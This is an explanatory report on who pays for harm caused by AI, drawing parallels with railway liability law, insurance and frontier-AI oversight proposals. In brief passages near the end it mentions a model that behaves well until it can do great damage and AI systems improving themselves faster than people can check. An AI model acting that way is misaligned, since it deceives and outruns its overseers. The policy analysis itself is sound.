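British drivers are liable only for negligence, so Britain needed a new rule for cars that drive themselves. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. It can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The person in the driving seat can also claim, unless the accident was wholly due to their carelessness in letting the car drive itself when it should not have. The insurer may refuse to cover an owner who altered the software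 without permission or knowingly failed to install a critical safety update. The rule applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves.

Japan applies its Automobile Liability Security Act of 1955 to self-driving cars. Anyone who operates a car for his own benefit must pay for death or injury unless he proves that he and the driver took care, that the victim or an outsider was at fault, and that the car had no defect. A software flaw that causes an accident is a defect, so the owner cannot avoid liability by blaming the software. A government study group decided in 2018 to keep this rule for self-driving cars and have insurers recover their payouts from manufacturers afterwards. The act does not cover damage to property.

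American states mostly apply their ordinary liability rules. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system and ordered it to pay about 243 million dollars, mostly in punitive damages. The victims' lawyers had to show what was wrong with the system, which the German pedestrian can leave to an insurer, but the award was far larger than she could expect.

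### Whether insurers will cover AI

These car rules depend on compulsory motor insurance. The EU's product directive does not require insurance, so a small app company may be unable to pay the damages for one serious injury.

American insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many of them use, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

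Insurers have little data for setting AI premiums, and they worry that many losses could occur at once. Railway accidents seldom happened on several lines on the same day for the same reason, but a faulty update to a widely used model could harm the customers of thousands of businesses within hours. An insurer that covered many of those businesses could not offset the losses with premiums from unaffected clients.

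Some insurers instead sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when a chatbot or similar tool performs badly. Insurers that sell this cover have a reason to test a system first, so premiums could reflect the risk of a particular model, much as private German insurers considered each firm's record before 1884.

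In Europe, insurance exclusions may take effect at the same time as the new liability. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a December press release for German insurance brokers, warns that businesses could face gaps in their cover from 9 December. Brokers earn money from such warnings, but the law firm Reed Smith also advises companies to check their policies for exclusions, because the EU's new product liability directive extends liability to software, lost data and psychological injury.

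## Where the railway record applies to advanced AI and where it does not

The railway record is a good guide to most of the harm that AI systems have done so far. When a patient takes the wrong dose or a car hits a pedestrian, some company had a degree of control over the machine, and money can make up for part of the loss, as in a railway accident. The record is a poor guide to harm on a scale that no train could cause. The most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models, may be able to do such harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon.

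### Accidents that insurers can count

A railway company could roughly estimate how many people it would injure next year, though not which ones. One derailment rarely caused another, so companies could spread the cost over thousands of fares. The cost of much AI harm can be predicted and spread in the same way. If a health app gives a dangerous answer once in ten million questions and receives a billion questions a year, it gives about a hundred dangerous answers a year, and after a few years its insurer will know roughly what they cost. Prussia's railways grew under a form of strict liability, so paying for harm like this is unlikely to stop companies from selling health apps.

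Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability can leave the people it protects worse off even if it makes AI safer, because it raises the cost of insuring against injury. Suppose strict liability adds $50 a year to the price of an app, prevents $20 worth of injuries per customer and saves each customer $15 on their own insurance. Each customer is then $15 a year worse off.

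The American workers who paid for compensation through lower wages may still have liked the bargain, because many could not buy enough insurance on their own. Geistfeld's objection is stronger where people already have good health and disability cover, and weaker for a pedestrian, who pays nothing towards the price of the car that hits her.

### Evidence inside the company

Railway passengers could not find out what had gone wrong inside the company, and AI users are in the same position. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argues in a summary of its model liability bill that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when a few developers hold all the evidence about design, training and safety.

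Defects can be harder to find in AI systems than in railways. An engineer could inspect a broken rail for a crack, but a developer with the full log of a conversation may still be unable to explain the model's answer. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that even under strict product liability it may be impossible to identify the defect in an AI system's design. Documents disclosed under an order can show that a company skipped a test, but not necessarily why the model went wrong. Section 25 avoided this problem because Prussian passengers never had to show a defect. Modern product liability requires proof of a defect, and presumptions of the kind Germany has adopted solve only part of the problem.

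### Signing the claim away

Prussian railways put liability waivers into tickets and employment contracts for thirty years, and an English court let a colliery owner use such waivers too. AI companies now use terms of service for the same purpose. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) reports that companies selling legal help by AI frequently limit their liability this way. According to the Future of Life Institute, frontier developers also use contracts with other businesses to shift responsibility to start-ups that can hardly test or repair the model.

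Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, would rely more on contracts. His *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) sketches a system in which AI agents negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use. A developer might promise generous cover to a florist and much less to a hospital. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers that took part would be safe from tort claims. Ball does not expect this system to handle catastrophes.

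A reader objected under the essay that the main question is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger who never signed a contract. Ball's contracts could include payments to strangers, but then two companies would decide the stranger's compensation between themselves. Britain addressed a milder version of this problem by requiring employers to get a certificate before they could replace the 1897 scheme with their own. Ball's minimum terms could do the same, provided someone checks the contracts against them.

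### What judges can do with old words

An essay from Big Think argues that judges, rather than legislatures, adapted American law to industry and can do the same for AI. Older case law would have required railways to fence their lines to keep livestock out. Courts in the Northern states made neighbouring farmers build the fences instead, because they thought the country needed railways quickly. The legal scholar Howard Schweber calls this "the duty to get out of the way". The essay suggests that courts could also use negligence law to encourage the use of AI, for example by finding a doctor negligent for ignoring a diagnostic tool that is provably better than humans.

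The fence cases fit the essay's argument less well than it suggests. Missouri later made railways pay double for animals killed where they had failed to fence, so a legislature had to reverse for its farmers what courts elsewhere had decided. The essay's remark that nobody passed an "Industrial Revolution Act" is fair for the Northern states but not for Prussia, which passed something close to one for railways in 1838.

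The railway record supports the claim that judges can apply existing legal terms to a new machine, as Japanese judges did when they called a level crossing a defective "structure". But it took them decades, and the essay concedes that cases take years, that state courts may disagree and that a catastrophe would probably bankrupt the company anyway.

Old legal terms can also mislead. Ball wrote that American manufacturers are strictly liable for badly designed products, then had to correct himself. In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose guidance many judges follow, adopted a test that weighs a design's risks against its benefits, which is closer to negligence. An American who sues over a chatbot's design may therefore have to prove something like carelessness, even though lawyers still call the rule strict.

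### One railway, several AI companies

Farwell's employer owned the track and the train and employed both the driver and the switchman. A single answer from a health app may involve a cloud provider, a model developer, a firm that retrained the model, the app company and the user. If the answer is wrong, any of them could have made the mistake, or none of them may have.

A rule that makes one company pay improves safety most when that company controls the danger, as the American results for factories and coal mines suggest. A medical app company can block some answers but usually cannot retrain the model, while the developer can retrain it but knows nothing about the patient. Holding both liable, as the new European rules allow, gives each a reason to be careful, but they will also spend money on lawyers to try to make the other pay.

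In an interview that Ball quotes, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said that no society will accept "AI did that" as an excuse. He is probably right, but that leaves open which person or company should be held responsible instead.

### Models that leave the rails

Locomotives stayed on the line, so a farmer whose field burned usually knew whose engines ran past it. Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The person who misuses a copy may be anonymous or too poor to pay damages, and the victim may never learn which model was involved.

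The Legal Priorities Project, a research group, recommended to the US Senate that developers be strictly liable for malicious use of models they publish or lose to theft. This would give victims someone to sue, but it would make publication much riskier for a university than for a rich company, and it would do little for victims who could not identify the model.

Copying also gives insurers more reason to fear many losses at once, because a flaw in a published model exists in every copy and the developer cannot fix all the copies.

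### When the harm is larger than the company

A bad crash could cost an English railway more than £100,000, but a large company could pay that. Suppose instead that an AI developer worth $300 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. A court can take no more than the company has, so the company expects to lose at most 0.1% of $300 billion, or $0.3 billion a year, which is 3% of the expected harm.

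This affects what the company will spend on safety. A programme that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would spare the public $5 billion a year in expected harm but save the company only $0.15 billion. A company that considered only its own finances would not pay for it. Strict liability would not change that, because the company would still have only $300 billion to lose.

Even 3% is too high an estimate. The $300 billion is what investors think the company's future profits are worth, and most of that would disappear after such a disaster.

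Some developers are now worth more. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, on 19 November, at about $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. At those values, the company could pay between 13% and 17.5% of a $10 trillion loss.

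Small companies reach the limit much sooner. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* draws on the economist Steven Shavell, who showed that people ignore any liability beyond what they own. A start-up can give the same wrong legal advice to thousands of customers and have almost nothing to pay them with. The table shows the largest share of a loss that three companies could pay:

| Harm | Start-up worth $10 million | Developer worth $300 billion | Developer worth $1.75 trillion |
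|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 100% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 0.001% | 30% | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 0.0001% | 3% | 17.5% |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses $20 billion as its practical test for frontier developers, because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that sum. Liability and insurance can still work for large developers much as they did for railways when losses are up to about that size, but neither the company nor its insurer can pay for losses far above it.

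Ball reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how managers behave. He thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to prevent extreme events, because the costs are so large that managers avoid thinking about them.

### Making near misses expensive

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has the most developed plan for closing this gap. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that courts make developers pay for that risk before a disaster happens, through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. If a developer's model caused a smaller accident that showed the developer had also risked a disaster, the developer would pay for that risk as well as the accident.

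Given the figures above, ordinary damages leave $9.7 billion of expected loss a year that nobody can collect. If such near misses happen every two years on average, each must cost the developer $19.4 billion, which it can afford. If they happen once a century, each must cost $970 billion, more than three times what the company is worth. The plan can work in full only if near misses happen, on average, at least once every 31 years or so.

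Weil acknowledges this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, where he writes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give warning. One example would be a model that behaved well until it could do great damage.

Companies might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without reducing the risk of a disaster. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a problem. He would base the size of the award on how strongly the small harm is correlated with the risk of a disaster, so a developer would pay heavily only for accidents whose prevention would also make a disaster less likely.

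That would be hard for a jury, which would have to estimate the chance of a disaster. If it estimated 0.1% when the true chance was 0.01%, the award would be about ten times too high. Railway companies could consult decades of accident returns, but Ball notes that good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk do not exist. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the near miss did $100 million of damage, an award of $19.4 billion would be 194 times the compensation.

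Weil has also argued with people who want liability to play a smaller part. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a "gap-filler" until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers create risks for other people without bearing them. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas favours a federal moratorium on state AI rules, partly because he thinks the norms for AI are too new for courts to apply existing tort law. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, answers that a moratorium could remove emerging means of accountability without replacing them.

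The railway record supports Weil against Frazier, since courts decided locomotive cases before there was an agreed standard of care for railways. It helps him less against the regulators. Liability did little to solve the coordination problem over freight car couplers, and Weil concedes a similar limit for AI: he does not think liability can make a lab pay for pushing its rivals to hurry.

### The case against strict liability

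Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American law makes people who blast rock or keep tigers pay for any injury that results, however careful they were, because these activities are uncommon and remain dangerous even when done carefully. He starts his case for strict liability from this rule and puts the development of frontier AI in the same class as these activities.

Some critics who share the concern about catastrophic AI think strict liability for its developers would be a mistake. They say that everybody recognised the dangers of trains, dynamite and nuclear plants, whereas experts disagree about those of AI, and that none of these earlier technologies acted on its own. They think it unfair to hold a developer liable after it took every available precaution, since nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. They also expect strict liability to turn back into a fault standard,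 because product law still requires a defect. They would prefer presumed fault, with clear duties that experts help to write, and they gave strict liability less than a 15% chance of political success.

The point about defects is sound, and the Japanese crossing cases support it. The argument from agreement has weaker historical support. Prussia adopted strict liability when it had one short line and hardly any accidents, so the rule did not depend on proven danger. Expert opinion has also shifted, since the heads of the leading labs now ask for legal limits.

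Fairness to the injured person matters too, because she bears the whole loss if a careful developer does not pay, even though she took no part in building the model. Savigny rejected presumed fault for spark fires for this reason. Harm without fault may be common with models that even their developers cannot explain.

### Two bills for the same disaster

State legislators have opposing proposals before them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model state bill, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, on the reasoning that no victim, deployer or start-up could absorb or insure such a loss. Many developers couldn't either if the loss exceeded a few hundred billion dollars.

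In Illinois, OpenAI has supported a bill that would limit lawsuits over the same kind of event. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes the April version, which covers the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. The bill would protect a developer that had published its safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

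The Illinois bill would protect developers more than English law protected railways. Even after *Vaughan*, a careless railway still had to pay for burned crops. Under the Illinois bill, a developer that was careless but not reckless could avoid liability.

Ball suggests a middle course, in which a company that meets agreed safety standards cannot be sued, or can be sued only for limited sums. The reader who knew the car industry doubted that this would hold in American courts. American carmakers follow international safety standards to export, but still get sued at home. Japanese judges likewise treated the transport ministry's crossing standards as a minimum. This protection would therefore have to be written into statute, and legislators would have to trust that the standards were good enough to replace a judge's opinion.

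Ball also warns against repeating what he regards as the great failure of American tort law. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he describes how mid-century reformers expected strict product liability and insurance to make companies compete on safety. Medical malpractice premiums then rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, some towns lost their insurance, and vaccine makers left the market. But malpractice claims depend on negligence, so his most striking figure does not show the effects of strict liability. Unlimited and unpredictable jury awards are an equally good explanation. German lawmakers limited that problem with ceilings and fixed payments.

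### Funds and compulsory insurance

In a 2018 study of steam locomotives, Gifford also predicts the law for self-driving cars. Gifford argues that four things decide which rule a society adopts: how often a technology injures people, how badly it injures them, how hard the claims are to prove, and how useful the technology is. For self-driving cars, Gifford expects something like workers' compensation, in which victims receive limited damages without having to prove who was at fault.

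The German and British rules for self-driving cars, which send the victim to a motor insurer, fit this prediction fairly well. The four factors are less convincing as a general law of history, because Prussia and England ran the same kind of locomotives and chose different rules. For frontier models, the second factor also has no upper limit, and a fixed-payment scheme works only if somebody can fund it.

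Compulsory insurance is easiest to justify for small companies. A start-up worth $10 million that had to carry $100 million of cover could pay victims ten times as much as it could alone, and the insurer would have a reason to test the start-up's product. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk by Weil, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes his version, in which the required cover would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance will probably not work unless somebody is liable. Germany's accident insurance is consistent with this, because the act of 1884 itself created the duty to pay.

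For larger losses, Ball suggests a collective scheme like the federally supported insurance of the American nuclear industry. Suppose five developers, each worth $300 billion, were liable for each other's disasters. Together they could pay $1.5 trillion, or 15% of a $10 trillion loss, whereas one alone could pay 3%. No developer would have more reason to prevent its own disaster, since it already stood to lose everything, but each would gain a strong reason to inspect the other four.

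Germany's employers' associations show how that might go. Their inspections did reduce accidents, but members also used the tariff against each other.

### Thirty-three years and thirteen months

Prussia passed its railway act in 1838, and the next major statute, the imperial act, came 33 years later. AI has changed much more in far less time. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was published. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

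The index measures useful work rather than danger, but it shows how quickly the thing a law regulates can change. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Dario Amodei, compares lawmakers to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he helps set the pace of AI development he describes.

The pace of technological change matters most for learning from accidents. The Düsseldorf officials needed six years to see that the act of 1871 was failing workers, and Germany needed another seven to replace it. In six years an AI company may release dozens of models. Experience rating, which bases premiums on past claims, has the same problem because a developer's past claims concern models it no longer sells. The German associations could use old records because steel mills changed slowly.

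Rules about who pays for accidents do not go out of date the way technical rules do. Section 25 of Prussia's railway law did not mention any type of engine, and it remained in force for property damage until 1940. By contrast, the Supreme Court had to interpret an American rule about couplers within a few years. A legislature that cannot keep up with frontier models could still decide early who bears an unexplained loss, as Prussia did, but it would have to do so before good statistics were available.

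### Inspectors, brakes and the proposals of November 2026

Britain and the United States did not leave railway safety to lawsuits. On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for similar powers over frontier AI. The table sets his main proposals, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports them, beside their nearest British counterparts:

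| Railways | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| The Board of Trade inspects new lines (from 1840) | Agencies or licensed firms test models for biological, cyber and control risks |
| Companies report accidents | Companies assess risks before training and disclose serious incidents |
| Inspectors investigate crashes | Evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access |
| The Board can order block signals and continuous brakes (from 1889) | The government can block a release, or training and use inside the company |
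| No close counterpart | A new model must wait before it helps to build the next one |

According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the waiting period would be 60 to 90 days. It is meant to prevent AI systems from improving themselves faster than people can check the results.

An inspector could wait until a railway line was ready because trains could not hurt anyone until they ran. A frontier model might do harm while its developer is still testing it, which is why Amodei wants regulators to have power over internal use as well as release.

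The comparison is weakest on remedies. The British act of 1889 and the American act of 1893 required companies to fit equipment that already worked. Nobody has a device that makes a frontier model safe the way continuous brakes hold a train that has broken apart. A regulator could demand tests and refuse approval, but could not yet tell a developer what to install.

The parallel is closer on coordination. Amodei argues that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, so only a law can secure compliance. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic, acting on its own, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a more capable model for research on its successors. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few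 months apart. A railway that bought automatic couplers before its competitors was in a similar position, because the benefit depended on them buying couplers too.

The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. British railway inspectors spent almost fifty years making recommendations that companies could ignore, until about 80 people died in the Armagh rail disaster.

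David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the large companies they are supposed to restrain. He says the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, so the strength of this objection depends on which models a statute covers. The German courts' trouble with the word "factory" suggests that this will be hard to define. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, which users can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Legislators would have to choose between imposing the costs Sacks describes on those models and leaving some of the danger outside the law.

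Industry influence can make a law too hard on newcomers. Germany's steam-roller operators, for example, paid too much under a tariff that other firms had voted for, which gives Sacks some support. But the railways mostly used their influence to weaken rules, as when the chairman of the Great Northern helped to limit the farmers' fire bill to claims of up to £100.

Sacks called fears about AI a growing "panic" and left safety to the developers, according to CBS News' September report *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Railways were also responsible for their own safety, and English companies went without spark arresters for decades when the courts did not require them.

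Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he revised the figure to 85. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

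Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would let both the Illinois bill's opponents and the Future of Life Institute try their own rules.
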